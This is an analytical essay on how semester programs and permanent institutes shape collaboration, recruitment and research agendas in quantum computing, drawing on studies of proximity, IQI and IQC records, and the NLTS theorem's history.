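The effect of lasting proximity is harder to measure, because people who want to work together often arrange to be near each other. Relocations help, since a move gives researchers new neighbours whom they may not have chosen. *Proximity Matters* (Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) reports that Christian Catalini studied laboratory relocations in Paris and found that being in the same place made two parties 3.5 times as likely to publish together. This figure and the 1.75-fold increase from ninety minutes together at Harvard measure different things over different periods, so they do not show that years together are worth twice as much. They do suggest that neighbours keep finding partners they would otherwise have missed, even in a city full of scientists.

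Distance also matters in AI research. Toobaee and colleagues examined 45,738 AI publications from 2000 to 2019 and found that researchers were less likely to publish together the further apart they worked, despite email and cheap flights. Sharing co-authors made more difference at greater distances, so a good network may partly replace a shared location. This is a correlation, and people may share co-authors because they already work on similar problems. But if the network itself helps, a program that introduces people from distant universities could keep producing collaborations after it ends.

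Boudreau and colleagues suggest that scientists can increasingly do joint work at a distance but still depend on meeting in person to find collaborators. If they are right, proximity helps people find collaborators mostly early on. Once two people at an institute know what each other can do, another year in adjacent offices adds little to that benefit. The work itself would have to justify the extra years, for example because the two share a laboratory or because one is a student who needs weekly supervision.

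A program also gives its participants more potential collaborators. Twenty researchers in an institute make 190 possible pairs, and they may have explored most of those by the end of the second year. Eighty people in a program make 3,160 pairs, although many of them are never there in the same week, and the next program brings a new set of people. Standing institutes can make up for this by hosting visitors, who introduce new people while the staff maintain continuity.

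### How much of this applies to a semester

None of these studies covers a semester, which is much longer than a conference and much shorter than a career in one building. The basic finding probably still applies, because it held for medical researchers, chemists and political scientists, and theorists presumably have the same trouble finding collaborators. The benefit is probably greatest among people from different disciplines who have never met, which favours programs in new fields over those that reunite an established community.

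The sizes of the effects do not carry over to KITP and the Simons Institute. Participants at Harvard and the Scialogs could win money by forming a team within weeks or even on the spot, a reward that neither institute offers. People who can spend two months at KITP also differ from people who can spare one evening, since they have more time to look for partners but may have arranged to come with an existing one.

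The hardest thing to establish is what the later weeks of a semester add. If fifteen minutes in a group of four makes so much difference, participants in a semester program may find most of their new partners in the first two weeks, and a short workshop would achieve that for less money. Zajdela and Landry say it is still unknown whether more time together stops helping after some point. If most partners do meet early, the case for a semester would depend mainly on what they do next. They can find out whether they work well together, learn each other's vocabulary and get through the hardest part of a proof at the same blackboard. A collaboration between a physicist and a computer scientist could well need this, but none of the experiments kept people together long enough to test it.

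Conversely, five weeks in the same building probably have less effect than a laboratory move. Catalini's figure for lasting proximity comes from laboratories, whose members share corridors as part of their ordinary jobs. A visitor who stays for five weeks has some of that contact, but spends part of the time settling in and part finishing work brought from home.

The evidence also gives organisers reason to reconsider unscheduled time. Hosts keep days free so participants can talk, which may suit people who already know whom they want to talk to, but others may spend the time with old friends. The Scialog groups worked because the organisers chose them, mixing disciplines and methods and separating people with close professional ties. A semester program could put everyone in three or four such groups during its first week and leave the rest of the calendar empty. This would cost almost nothing,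 and the experiments support it more than they support adding another workshop.

### The history of one theorem

One result that followed a semester together at the Simons Institute concerns entanglement, the quantum link between particles that makes it impossible to describe each of them separately. Proving it took two papers.

One can build a complicated quantum state by applying a circuit to a simple one. A circuit is a series of layers of two-qubit operations, and its depth is the number of layers. After t layers, a qubit can be entangled with at most 2^t others, so three layers can entangle it with no more than eight, even in a system of a million qubits. Theorists call a state trivial if a fixed number of layers can build it however large the system gets. An ordinary computer can check the energy of a trivial state.

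In 2014 Michael Freedman and Matthew Hastings conjectured that some local Hamiltonians have no low-energy trivial states (NLTS). Researchers already knew that ground states can be highly entangled. The conjecture goes further, because it requires that every state within a fixed fraction of the energy range above the ground state need a circuit whose depth grows with the system. Roughly speaking, some materials should stay deeply entangled even above their lowest energy. If no such system existed, the quantum PCP conjecture would also be false, on standard assumptions. That conjecture holds that even roughly estimating the ground-state energy is in general too hard for a quantum computer.

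Anshu and Nirkhe (2020) came close to a proof in *Circuit lower bounds for low-energy states of quantum code Hamiltonians*. They used Hamiltonians built from quantum error-correcting codes, which store k qubits of information in n physical qubits so that no small group of physical qubits reveals what is stored. If a shallow circuit could produce a low-energy state of such a system, each qubit would depend on only a few others. They showed that a related state, which looks almost the same on every small group of qubits, could then have only a little entropy, a measure of how mixed a state is. But that state must have at least k qubits' worth of entropy, so if k is large enough, the shallow circuit cannot exist.

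For suitable codes in which k grows in proportion to n, they proved that any state with energy at most εn needs a depth of at least about log(1/ε). This depth increases without limit if ε shrinks as the system grows, but the conjecture keeps ε fixed, so the bound guarantees only a fixed number of layers. Any improvement on the bound would therefore have proved the conjecture.

Anurag Anshu and Chinmay Nirkhe both took part in the Simons Institute's spring 2020 program, The Quantum Wave in Computing. They credited the program in the acknowledgements of their 2020 paper, which nearly proved the important NLTS conjecture. In 2022 they completed the proof with Nikolas Breuckmann in *NLTS Hamiltonians from good quantum codes*. Anshu and Breuckmann then helped to organise the institute's spring 2024 quantum program.

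It is less clear how much the program caused. Anshu and Nirkhe write that they completed part of the work while they were participants, but they do not say that they met or had the idea there. Nirkhe had already published related work in 2018 with Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley and Henry Yuen, and he was based in Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, so he would probably have kept working on the problem without the program. We can't tell from the acknowledgements whether Anshu would have joined him, which is what we would most like to know. The participants also had only about two months of the program together in person, because the San Francisco Bay Area went into lockdown in mid-March 2020.

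The Challenge Institute for Quantum Computation, a research institute led from Berkeley, also has a good claim to some of the credit. Both authors list it as an affiliation and thank the National Science Foundation for a grant to it. The foundation announced the institute in July 2020, with $25 million over five years. The spring program had already ended, so this money could not have brought the two authors to it, but it did support them by the time they published. Anshu's other affiliation was the Simons Institute, so he still had a base in Berkeley after most participants had gone home. The Challenge Institute later paid for visits to the Simons Institute too, so money for a standing institute was also supporting a temporary gathering.

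The final proof also depended on work done elsewhere. It used codes whose storage capacity and resistance to errors both grow in proportion to their size. In 2020 nobody knew whether codes of the required kind existed, and Pavel Panteleev and Gleb Kalachev found the first ones in 2021. Without their discovery, Anshu, Breuckmann and Nirkhe could not have proved the theorem in the way they did, however much time they had spent together. Probably the program gave two people with a promising idea concentrated time and useful company, and longer appointments let them continue. Both forms contributed, so a funder who had paid for only one could have overstated its role by claiming the whole result.

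### Why counting papers does not settle it

Many hosts count the papers that thank them. The 2020 paper could appear in the totals of the Simons Institute and the Berkeley-led institute, and perhaps also in IBM's, since Nirkhe thanks IBM for an internship. If all three included it, adding their totals would count it three times. The Newton Institute's total may include projects that began elsewhere and would have finished elsewhere. Such counts can also be too low, because two people who meet at a program and start a project three years later may not thank the host. Nobody can tell from the total which of these errors is larger.

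Citations are no better as evidence of cause. KITP came first in an index of research impact that Anne Kinney published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2007. The index starts from an institution's h, the largest number such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. It then adjusts for the total number of papers, so that large institutions do not rank first by size alone. Papers associated with KITP are therefore highly cited for their number, but KITP selects good physicists and ripe topics, which would produce highly cited papers in most places.

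A visit might raise citations without improving the research. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the same cancelled political science meeting to study 29,142 papers, and found that presenting a paper at the conference raised its likelihood of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Participants at KITP spend weeks hearing about each other's work, so they presumably cite it more often as well. This benefits the authors, but it is different from starting a new collaboration.

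KITP could find out more from records it already keeps. Its attendance plans show which participants overlapped and which came to the same program at different times. KITP could compare how often pairs in each group went on to write a paper together, leaving out those who already had. Friends may choose the same weeks, which would exaggerate the effect, so a better test would be to assign offices at random and see whether neighbours write more papers together.

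A single program would be too small for such a test. Sixty participants make 1,770 pairs, and at the rates seen at Harvard only three to five of those would start working together. But the thirteen programs KITP ran in its latest reporting year make at least 22,000 pairs in total, nearly as many as at Harvard. A joint paper takes much longer than a grant application, so the host would have to wait several years for results, though assigning the offices by lot would add no expense in the meantime.

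## Recruitment: who enters the field and who stays

Two people can meet at a program, write a good paper in a new field and then go back to their old ones, leaving the new field with no more researchers than before. For the field to gain researchers, someone has to persuade established scientists to change topic, train students and recent PhDs until they can direct their own work, and pay both groups for years. Persuading scientists through a program costs little, but a program can't give anyone a lasting job.

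### Established researchers who change topic

A new field can recruit tenured professors cheaply, because their universities keep paying their salaries and rarely object to a change of subject. John Preskill moved into quantum information while keeping his job at Caltech. According to Zierler's *John Preskill* (2021), an oral history interview for the American Institute of Physics, he had been waiting for the Superconducting Super Collider, the accelerator his generation of particle physicists was counting on, until Congress cancelled it in 1993. About a month after Shor found his factoring algorithm, Artur Ekert visited Caltech and mentioned it in a talk. Preskill had already learned some quantum information theory to help him think about black holes, and he and Jeff Kimble began to hold joint group meetings.

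Most professors are less ready to move than someone whose field has just lost its main experiment. They need free time to learn a new subject, and when a program offers it, their universities bear most of the expense. Even funders who pay for research leave expect the university to share the cost. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Fellows in Mathematics* pays for at most half of a year's leave, and the university must pay the professor in full for the rest. UC Santa Cruz's *Two open calls* (2025) says that applicants must already be eligible for a sabbatical or similar leave, which the grant can then double in length.

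Short meetings inside a standing institute can have the same effect. Oskar Painter, a Caltech experimentalist, led a group that made small mechanical oscillators behave quantum mechanically. He then switched to building superconducting devices for quantum computing, largely because of discussions at the annual retreat of the Institute for Quantum Information and Matter (IQIM), Preskill told Zierler. Painter brought his fabrication expertise, and again nobody had to find him a new salary. Preskill was describing the influence of his own institute as its director, but his account suggests that discussions persuaded Painter, and a temporary program can provide those too.

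The arrangement works less well for junior researchers, because the home employer that makes the semester cheap also has a large say in what they do next. Postdocs who come to the Simons Institute (2016) as fellows need approval from their home institution, which expects them back. A professor who returns home can keep working on the new topic, but a postdoc paid from somebody else's grant may have to return to that grant's topic.

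### What IQI did for its postdocs

IQI, the theory institute from which IQIM grew, reported to the NSF on an award that ran from September 2008 to August 2014 (the research grants database Grantome reproduces the report). In those six years, IQI appointed 25 postdocs for terms of one to three years. Thirteen went on to faculty posts. The other twelve were all still doing fundamental quantum information research, at Caltech or elsewhere, although some had not had much time to leave the field.

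In the institute's first fourteen years, 34 of its former postdocs moved to faculty posts or to staff scientist posts at national laboratories. Thirteen went to jobs in the United States, nine in Europe, six in Canada and six elsewhere. The total was 16 after about seven years, according to an earlier summary, so the rate stayed roughly constant.

The NSF's 2008 award was worth $3,837,500, or about $295,000 for each of the 13 postdocs who moved to a faculty post. The institute spent more per placement, because from 2011 it pooled the award with other NSF money and the Moore Foundation's gift. The figure is similar over a longer period. The first and third NSF awards total $8.8 million, or about $260,000 for each of the 34 placements, excluding the second award.

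Besides postdocs, the money supported nearly 200 visits, most lasting a week or more, and 11 graduate students, seven of whom had received PhDs by the end. IQI members published 240 papers in the period. So $295,000 is a lower bound on what IQI spent per placement, but not the price of adding one more professor to the field.

IQI's rate still gives programs a target. To match it, a semester program that cost the Simons Foundation $1.1 million to $1.5 million would have to lead four or five of its roughly eighty participants into faculty posts in the field. Good programs may well do this, but the count should include only people who would not have got such posts otherwise, and the same goes for IQI's thirteen.

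Preskill modelled the institute on the particle theory group he knew, and looked for people with some common interests and different backgrounds. He told Zierler that he put computer scientists in offices with physicists "so those guys would talk." Nobody seems to have measured whether sharing offices worked, though it fits the evidence on small groups.

The postdocs also met many possible employers. Almost 40 visitors came in the institute's first year or so, staying from several days to several months (Preskill, 2001, *Caltech Establishes IQI*). A postdoc who stayed for two years could discuss work in progress with dozens of established people, any of whom might later hire them or write them a reference.

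A stable group of postdocs can also take over some of the teaching that senior researchers have no time for. As a graduate student at Harvard in the 1970s, Preskill avoided the most popular adviser, Sidney Coleman, because students had to queue outside his office. He worked instead with Steven Weinberg, who gave him little guidance. His closest thing to a mentor was a postdoc, Michael Peskin, who started him on his first serious research project. At IQI, postdocs helped mentor undergraduates on 20 summer research projects during the 2008 award. Program fellows can help students in the same way, but they leave after a semester, and the students then have to find someone else.

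### What happened to the program fellows

The Simons Institute has had far more fellows than IQI had postdocs. According to its *Simons Berkeley Research Fellowship Call for Applications*, it expected to award about 25 fellowships for 2014–15, as many as the postdocs IQI appointed in six years. There seems to be no published record of how many fellows later got permanent posts, or how many still work on the topic of the program they attended, so claims about whether these programs recruit people into a field rely on anecdotes.

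A host could compile such a record in a few days from its files and participants' web pages. UC Santa Cruz's *Student and postdocs alumni* lists people who attended a Kavli summer program in astrophysics, with their affiliations then and now. One graduate student from the 2016 program is now permanent faculty in Paris. The list also includes a postdoc who left research and became head of analytics at a company.

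It would be more useful for judging recruitment to know how many Simons fellows were new to the program's topic and still working on it five years later than to have a list of jobs. Many fellows already hold a good postdoc or a junior faculty post when they arrive, so most would probably do well even if the semester had no effect.

Fellowships are cheap enough that even a modest effect could justify them. SLMath, a mathematics host institute in Berkeley, offered six to eight semester-long postdoctoral fellowships in one of its autumn 2025 programs. According to UBC's *Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute (formerly MSRI) Postdoctoral Fellowship*, each fellow receives $7,200 a month for five months, or $36,000, plus insurance and travel. Stipends for eight fellows would total $288,000, about what the NSF paid for one faculty placement at IQI. If one of the eight became a professor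 in the field and would otherwise have left it, the fellowships would have done about as well as IQI for the money. But someone else would have had to employ that person between the fellowship and the professorship.

### Who creates the permanent posts

Universities pay for most lasting jobs in basic research, so a funder who wants a field to keep its recruits has to influence what universities hire for. Preskill's remarks to Caltech about IQIM suggest that a named centre can help a funder do this. In the decade before his 2021 interview with Zierler, Caltech hired twelve young faculty members in quantum science across physics, chemistry, computer science, electrical engineering, materials science and applied physics.

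Faculty candidates have good reason to care about a centre that cuts across departments. A chemist who works on quantum devices might be the only one in a chemistry department, with no one to share students or equipment with. A centre shows the candidate that there are colleagues elsewhere on campus and some money for joint work. A temporary program can't provide the same assurance, since its participants will have left by the time a new professor arrives.

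Some support for this comes from Canada. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021) also covers IQC at Waterloo. In its surveys, a critical mass of top-quality researchers was one of the most common reasons for joining IQC. Half of the IQC faculty who answered also named access to researchers at nearby Perimeter. The evaluators warn that many respondents benefit from the funding and may have been generous in their answers. The surveys also cover only people who came, so they can't show what mattered to those who went elsewhere.

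Interest in quantum technology was also growing quickly in these years, so Caltech might have hired several of the twelve without IQIM. Some of them would surely have found quantum posts at other universities. The gain for the field is the number of posts that Caltech would otherwise have given to other subjects, and nobody outside its hiring committees could estimate that.

Even a rich institute adds professors slowly. In 2008 IQC began a $300 million expansion that included a new building and an endowment. Industry Canada (2013) found that the number of postdocs and graduate students more than doubled over the next few years while the faculty hardly grew. The table combines that report's figures with those of the 2021 evaluation.

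| Year | Faculty | Postdocs | Graduate students | Juniors per faculty member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 18 | 20 | 48 | 3.8 |
| 2013–14 | 20 | 46 | 104 | 7.5 |
| 2019–20 | 32 | 65 | 203 | 8.4 |

By the later evaluation, each faculty member at the Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC) had more than twice as many students and postdocs to supervise as in 2009. The two evaluations may count students slightly differently, but the trend is clear. IQC's goal in 2013 was 33 faculty members, and six years later it had 32. Interviewees said that competition for researchers was extremely strong and that they would rather hire well than quickly. In 2023–24, IQC recruited one new faculty member. More than 65% of the students and postdocs who answered the later survey said that the chance of mentorship had attracted them. A funder who founds an institute to relieve a shortage of supervisors should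 expect it to add juniors much faster than supervisors, at least for the first ten years, unless it limits how many juniors it admits.

### Would they have become leaders anyway?

Preskill regards founding and leading IQI as probably the most impactful thing he has done, because so many of the people who came through it now lead research. But their success doesn't show how much IQI helped them, because it may have chosen people who would have become leaders anywhere. Preskill's own account supports this. He told Zierler that in the early 2000s the institute could get almost any outstanding postdoc it wanted, because few others were competing for them. IQC could also be selective. According to Industry Canada, between 87 and 119 people a year applied for its postdoc positions, and it took between 5 and 18.

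But the lack of competition also counts in IQI's favour. If few employers wanted quantum information postdocs in 2000, a talented person whom IQI turned away might have had to take a job in another subject, and might have become a leader in string theory or ordinary computer science instead. The objection therefore weakens the claim that IQI made its postdocs good researchers much more than the claim that it kept good researchers in quantum information. It still has some force against the second claim, because some of IQI's postdocs would have found a place at IBM, which already had a distinguished quantum theory group, or at one of the two Waterloo institutes, which opened soon afterwards.

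This reply becomes weaker as a field grows. By 2013, interviewees were telling Industry Canada that IQC's facilities had attracted top researchers and students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Canada benefited, but if those people would have joined another quantum laboratory, the field as a whole gained little. The same $295,000 probably recruits more people when a field has few jobs than when several institutes are competing for the same candidates.

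Institutes could estimate how much their posts help keep people in the field by tracking the candidates they nearly hired. IQC must have had a shortlist each year, and the candidates who just missed out were presumably almost as good as those who were just good enough to be hired. If two thirds of the people it hired were still in the field ten years later and only one third of the near misses were, the post itself probably made a difference. Institutes could also compare their hires with people who turned down an offer, since they had judged both groups good enough to hire. Neither Canadian evaluation lists such a comparison among its methods, which are mainly interviews, surveys, document reviews and counts of papers and people.

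### What a semester and a two-year post reveal

A short stay also gives potential employers some evidence about a fellow. In a semester, colleagues can learn whether someone understands new ideas quickly, explains things well to people from another discipline and is good to work with. They will not usually see the person choose a problem, get stuck, decide whether to give it up and finish something. Many visitors arrive with half-written papers, so what they publish during a program may reflect their previous job more than their stay. Employers in AI safety have similarly limited evidence about someone who has just finished a three-month fellowship.

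A two-year post allows time for a first project and the start of a second, which the postdoc is more likely to have chosen alone. It may also show whether the postdoc can supervise, as some did with IQI's summer students. Supervision matters a great deal in a field short of senior researchers. But this evidence comes late, because applications for academic jobs are often due nearly a year before the jobs start. A postdoc on a two-year contract may have to apply after little more than a year, when the first project is barely finished.

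Preskill's early career shows why it is risky to judge researchers too soon. In his fourth year as a graduate student, he had published nothing, his adviser was not interested in his main idea, and *Physical Review Letters* rejected his first paper. Someone who watched him only during the semester of the rejection could easily have concluded that he had no future in research. But he revised the paper, the journal accepted it, and that one paper attracted enough attention to get him good postdoc offers.

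Preskill was more careful when he recruited Alexei Kitaev, whom Caltech hired in stages. Kitaev was a little-known Russian physicist when Preskill heard about him from a colleague who had met him at a conference in Japan. Preskill read his paper, which reformulated Shor's algorithm more generally, and invited him for a short visit in 1997. On the first day, Kitaev explained an idea for storing quantum information in exotic particles called anyons, so that local disturbances could not damage it. Preskill had studied both anyons and error correction without connecting them, and understood within fifteen minutes how good the idea was.

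Even so, Kitaev came back the following year only as a visiting professor, paid from a defence research grant, and taught a course with Preskill. When the NSF money for IQI arrived in 2000, Preskill first used it to hire Kitaev as a senior research associate, a grant-funded post without teaching duties. Kitaev later became a full professor with a named chair. The defence agency had already cut its own five-year award after two years, and without the institute's grant there might have been no salary for him between the visit and the chair.

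Perimeter routinely recruits students through a similar sequence. It invites undergraduates for two weeks in the summer, and it recruited six of the first group into its one-year master's program. About two thirds of its PhD students since 2015 have come from that master's program, so it could judge most of them on a year's work before committing to several more years.

A funder could do the same with program fellows. The NSF paid about $153,500 for each postdoc IQI appointed, including a share of the visits and other costs. That is roughly what four SLMath fellows receive in stipends. For the price of two such postdocs, a funder could bring in four fellows for a semester and offer the most promising one a bridging post. It would also need to consider candidates who had never been fellows, or it would miss people who could not leave home for a semester or who, like Preskill, had an unlucky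 semester.

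## Agenda-setting: who decides what the field works on

Researchers choose their own problems, but they tend to choose from what colleagues are discussing, what a student can finish in time and what somebody will fund. A temporary program can influence what colleagues discuss by getting dozens of people to talk about the same few questions for a semester. A permanent institute can pay people to work on one question for ten years, even if hardly anyone else is discussing it.

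### From a written theme to other people's research

Organisers compete to run a program by submitting a written theme, and the winning theme shapes the guest list. KITP's 2001 quantum program had chaos in its title, which gave specialists in chaotic systems a reason to apply and the organisers a reason to want them. Organisers have even more control at the symposia that the Simons Foundation runs separately from the Berkeley institute. The foundation invites the people the organisers recommend, pays all their expenses and requires them to attend every event.

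The host also influences the agenda by choosing which programs to run at the same time. KITP coordinated its 2001 quantum program with one on nanoscience, whose participants presumably knew a lot about materials for building qubits. In spring 2024 the Simons Institute ran its quantum program alongside one on error-correcting codes. Two years earlier, the NLTS proof had relied on newly discovered codes, so specialists in the two subjects had plenty to discuss.

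Most researchers in the field never attend the program. They learn about its theme through lectures, surveys and lists of open problems, and the theme changes the field's agenda only if some of them start working on it.

### The quantum themes, 1996 to 2024

KITP, the Newton Institute and the Simons Institute ran at least eight quantum gatherings in these years.

| Year | Host | Title |
|---|---|---|
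| 1996 | KITP | Quantum Coherence and Decoherence (a four-day conference) |
| 1999 | Newton Institute | Complexity, Computation and the Physics of Information |
| 2001 | KITP | Quantum Information: Entanglement, Decoherence and Chaos |
| 2009 | KITP | Quantum Information Science |
| 2014 | Simons Institute | Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity |
| 2020 | Simons Institute | The Quantum Wave in Computing |
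| 2021 | Simons Institute | Summer Cluster in Quantum Computation |
| 2024 | Simons Institute | Quantum Algorithms, Complexity, and Fault Tolerance |

In 1996 physicists still disagreed about whether a large quantum computer could ever work. Decoherence, the loss of quantum behaviour through contact with the surroundings, seemed likely to ruin any long computation. John Preskill expanded his remarks for a panel into a paper, *Quantum computing*, published in the *Proceedings of the ITP Conference on Quantum Coherence and Decoherence* (1998). In it he asked the field whether anyone would want a quantum computer, whether one could be built, and what hardware it would need.

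Most of the argument was about the second question. The French physicist Serge Haroche pointed out that a single error in one qubit can spoil a highly entangled state. Correcting errors takes extra qubits and extra operations, which create more opportunities for error. Preskill replied that several groups had now shown that correction can still win. If the chance of an error in each operation is below a critical value, a computer can run for as long as its users like. The price is that it must spread each piece of information over a larger block of qubits as the computation gets longer:

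block size ∝ (log of the computation's length)^2.8

Squaring the number of steps, from a million to a trillion, doubles the logarithm, so the block only has to be about seven times as large.

Haroche also doubted that experimenters could reach a low enough error rate. In a trapped-ion computer, stronger lasers speed up the operations but also push ions into the wrong states, which under fairly general assumptions keeps the error rate from falling below about one in a million per operation. Preskill thought that one in a million was a reasonable target and might be good enough. The sceptics therefore helped set the agenda, because answering them gave experimenters a number to aim for. Preskill also listed open problems, including what to do with a machine of only a few dozen qubits and whether a quantum computer could quickly tell if two networks are the same apart from their labels.

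The conference brought sceptics and optimists together while the results on error correction were new, and everyone else could read both sides of the argument when the proceedings came out more than a year later. We can't credit the conference with the results themselves, because people had brought them along.

### The Newton Institute in 1999

The Newton Institute's program ran from 10 May to 20 August 1999. Its organisers, Knight, Solovay and colleagues, described it in their report, *Complexity, Computation and the Physics of Information*, as the first major workshop in the area, although KITP's conference had taken place two and a half years earlier.

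The program's arrangements were shaky. Andreas Albrecht, who first proposed it, moved from Imperial College London to California in 1998, so Peter Knight of Imperial joined so that one organiser would still live in Britain. Building work then forced the organisers to move the workshops at a late stage to New Hall, a Cambridge college. They described the workshops' finances as "somewhat precarious". The organisers say that so much activity was possible only because a new network of the European Science Foundation agreed to hold its first meeting together with the workshops.

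In the program's second week, about 100 researchers came to the main workshop, on entanglement and quantum information processing. They included chemists, computer scientists, mathematicians and even cosmologists. Many of the talks reported unpublished work, so participants could change their plans months before the papers came out.

Participants disagreed about nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses the magnetism of atomic nuclei in a liquid. At the time, only NMR and trapped ions had demonstrated simple quantum operations. NMR was further ahead, but it used about 10^23 molecules at once and could not scale up to many qubits. Some participants doubted that it counted as quantum computing. Participants also compared two defences against decoherence: correcting errors after they happen, and storing information in combinations of states that the noise does not affect. The theorists were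 starting to treat entanglement as a resource with its own rules. Michael Nielsen of Caltech presented a new mathematical structure for studying it, and Martin Plenio of Imperial showed that entanglement can help a process without being used up.

The program may have had its largest effect on funding. Many of the European participants applied together for money from the European Union, which had committed 16 million euros to the field, roughly three times the National Science Foundation's first grant to IQI. Knight and colleagues wrote that essentially every senior participant was now part of the new European collaboration. Grants influence what people work on for years, so an alliance formed in Cambridge could affect the field's agenda more than any talk given there.

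But the EU had committed the money to the field, not to these participants, who might have applied together anyway. The science foundation's network had started in early 1999, months before anyone arrived in Cambridge. Having so many applicants in one place probably made the joint bids easier to write, and perhaps brought in people from outside the network. The organisers also wrote their report too early to know what the collaboration would achieve.

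### What survived from one program to the next

The organisers of the 2001 theme at KITP identified specific gaps. Theorists still didn't know how much information a noisy quantum link can carry, or how hard various problems are for a quantum computer. The organisers also wanted to examine some of the idealised assumptions behind the theory of decoherence, such as the assumption that noise affects each qubit independently. They hoped the study of chaos would help. Simple models treated a qubit's surroundings as a collection of well-behaved oscillators, but real surroundings may be chaotic, and interactions between qubits might make the computer itself chaotic.

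By 2009 the theme was much broader. KITP's *Quantum Information Science* lists seven topics, including algorithms, cryptography and physical implementations, and encourages experimentalists to apply. The organisers now wanted to spread existing ideas as well as find new ones, because the field had many powerful techniques but few people knew them all.

Putting a topic in a program's title does not guarantee it a place in the field's plans eight years later. Chaos was in the title of the 2001 program but is not on the 2009 list, which includes error correction, decoherence and complexity theory. Perhaps the 2001 participants found chaos less useful than the organisers had hoped, or the new organisers had other interests. Only DiVincenzo coordinated both programs.

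The Simons Institute chose a narrower theme in 2014. The 124-page survey *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity*, by Sevag Gharibian and three colleagues, grew out of a reading group at Berkeley a year before that spring's program. An early aim was to introduce the program's participants to the field, and the authors improved the survey with feedback from the program. Its chapter on why physicists care about Hamiltonians came out of two talks that the physicist Ignacio Cirac gave at the institute. Computer scientists who never went to Berkeley can therefore learn from the survey what a leading physicist wanted them to work on.

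The survey's questions include which natural systems have a ground state that an ordinary computer can describe briefly, and when such a computer can predict a phase transition. Steven White's method already found the ground states of many chains of particles in practice, but nobody fully understood why it worked. In 2007 Matthew Hastings proved that if a chain has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, the entanglement between its two halves stays below a fixed limit however long the chain is. This result, known as an area law, helped explain why White's method succeeded.

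The 2014 program came well after the main breakthroughs. Alexei Kitaev proved the subject's founding theorem in 1999, and the first efficient algorithm for a quantum version of a standard constraint problem dates from 2006. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on a European grant for the same subject, describes a shift over the previous decade from building computers and finding algorithms towards understanding physics. The program joined a shift already under way, though it may have sped it up.

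It also helped the subject reach other audiences. Dorit Aharonov, a computer scientist, gave a public lecture on it during the program. The following year, she and Cirac were scheduled to review the quantum PCP conjecture and Hamiltonian complexity at a meeting at MPIPKS, a physics institute in Dresden, that also covered mainstream condensed matter topics. We don't know whether the organizers would have invited them without the Berkeley program.

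The theme was still alive in 2020, although the title of that year's Simons Institute program named no particular problem. The NLTS conjecture, which Anshu and Nirkhe nearly proved that year, is about local Hamiltonians. Another collaboration that began at the program led to *Hamiltonian Complexity in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2021). In the thermodynamic limit, physicists treat a very large system as infinite, whereas computer scientists usually ask how a problem's difficulty grows with its size. The paper's acknowledgements credit Cirac with highlighting the importance of studying this limit. He had explained the motives of physics to computer scientists in 2014, and he was still influencing their choice of problems several years later.

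The 2024 program had fault tolerance in its title, which means making a computer reliable even though all its parts, including those that correct errors, are unreliable. This was Preskill's second question from 1996. The six organisers included Anshu, Breuckmann and Patrick Hayden, who had been one of the young researchers at IQI.

### How an institute sets an agenda

An institute sets its agenda mostly by hiring. IQI hired Kitaev, who wanted to protect quantum information by storing it in anyons. In December 2001, fifteen months after IQI opened, Preskill gave the first scientific talk at KITP's *ITP Conference on Quantum Information*. The talk, "Topological quantum memory", was on the same line of research. The topic IQI had chosen by hiring Kitaev was now also on a temporary program's agenda. IQI can keep influencing the field like this for decades if former postdocs, such as Hayden, organise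 programs elsewhere.

Permanent staff can also keep working on a problem when it goes out of fashion. Preskill told Caltech that quantum computers might take 20 years or longer to have a broad impact on society, and that theorists like him would meanwhile look for uses for the machines of 30 years from now. Few semester programs could justify a plan like that. In 2009, when KITP could offer the field a few months, the *QIS Workshop Report* called for a decade or more of focused attention from government agencies and national laboratories.

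After IQI's expansion in 2011, researchers at Caltech began discussing how to turn some of the theories into experiments, according to Spiros Michalakis, who manages the institute's outreach. Members of its faculty now lead a quantum computing centre that Amazon's cloud business runs on the campus. Preskill says that students of quantum gravity now have to know about quantum information, which was not true when the institute began. The institute wasn't solely responsible for that change, since researchers in many places worked on the connection.

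### A two-day meeting that preceded an institute

The workshop that preceded IQI took place in Arlington, Virginia, on 28 and 29 October 1999. The National Science Foundation's *Quantum Information Science* lists nine people on the workshop's steering committee, including Preskill, Kimble, DiVincenzo and Umesh Vazirani, who later helped organise the Simons Institute's 2024 program. The members came from IBM, a federal standards laboratory and several universities. The foundation wanted Bennett, DiVincenzo and colleagues to review the state of the field, explore its potential impact and recommend how to support quantum research over the long term.

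IQI opened eleven months after the two-day meeting and still exists. The meeting is the best example in quantum computing of a short meeting with a lasting result. It helped that the participants already agreed on a good deal and that their host had money to spend.

It is hard to know how much the workshop itself achieved. The foundation must already have been interested in the field to hold the workshop. Preskill and Kimble had been running joint group meetings for years and would probably have applied for any suitable grant. The workshop most likely gave the foundation a recommendation that physicists and computer scientists from rival institutions all supported, which a proposal from Caltech alone could not provide.

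There was also a conflict of interest, though a common one. Within a year, two of the nine people who had advised the foundation on long-term support were running an institute it funded. A new field has so few experts that a funder can hardly avoid asking people who stand to benefit. But it could ask researchers from neighbouring fields, who have less to gain, to read the recommendations before it acts on them.

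In both 1999 cases, a funder had money available or was deciding how to spend it when the researchers met. A meeting without such a funder might produce an equally good list of problems but leave the work on them unfunded.

### Fashion and follow-up

Hosts choose topics that are already popular, partly because they have offices to fill. SLMath's *Call for Proposals* asks for programs in areas of current research interest, and the Simons Foundation judges new series of symposia partly on how timely their topics are. This makes it hard for a neglected problem to regain attention, since it can't get a program without a research community, which may not form until there is a program.

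In quantum computing, hosts have taken up topics both late and early. The 2014 program came fifteen years after its founding theorem, but KITP held its 1996 conference only two years after Shor's algorithm, when serious physicists still thought the project hopeless and neither IQI nor Waterloo's institute existed. So hosts can move early, at least for a short event. SLMath also partly offsets the pull of fashionable topics by inviting proposals for a series called "Revisiting Fundamental Problems", alongside its "Hot Topics" workshops. These are only workshops, however, and a neglected problem may need years of work.

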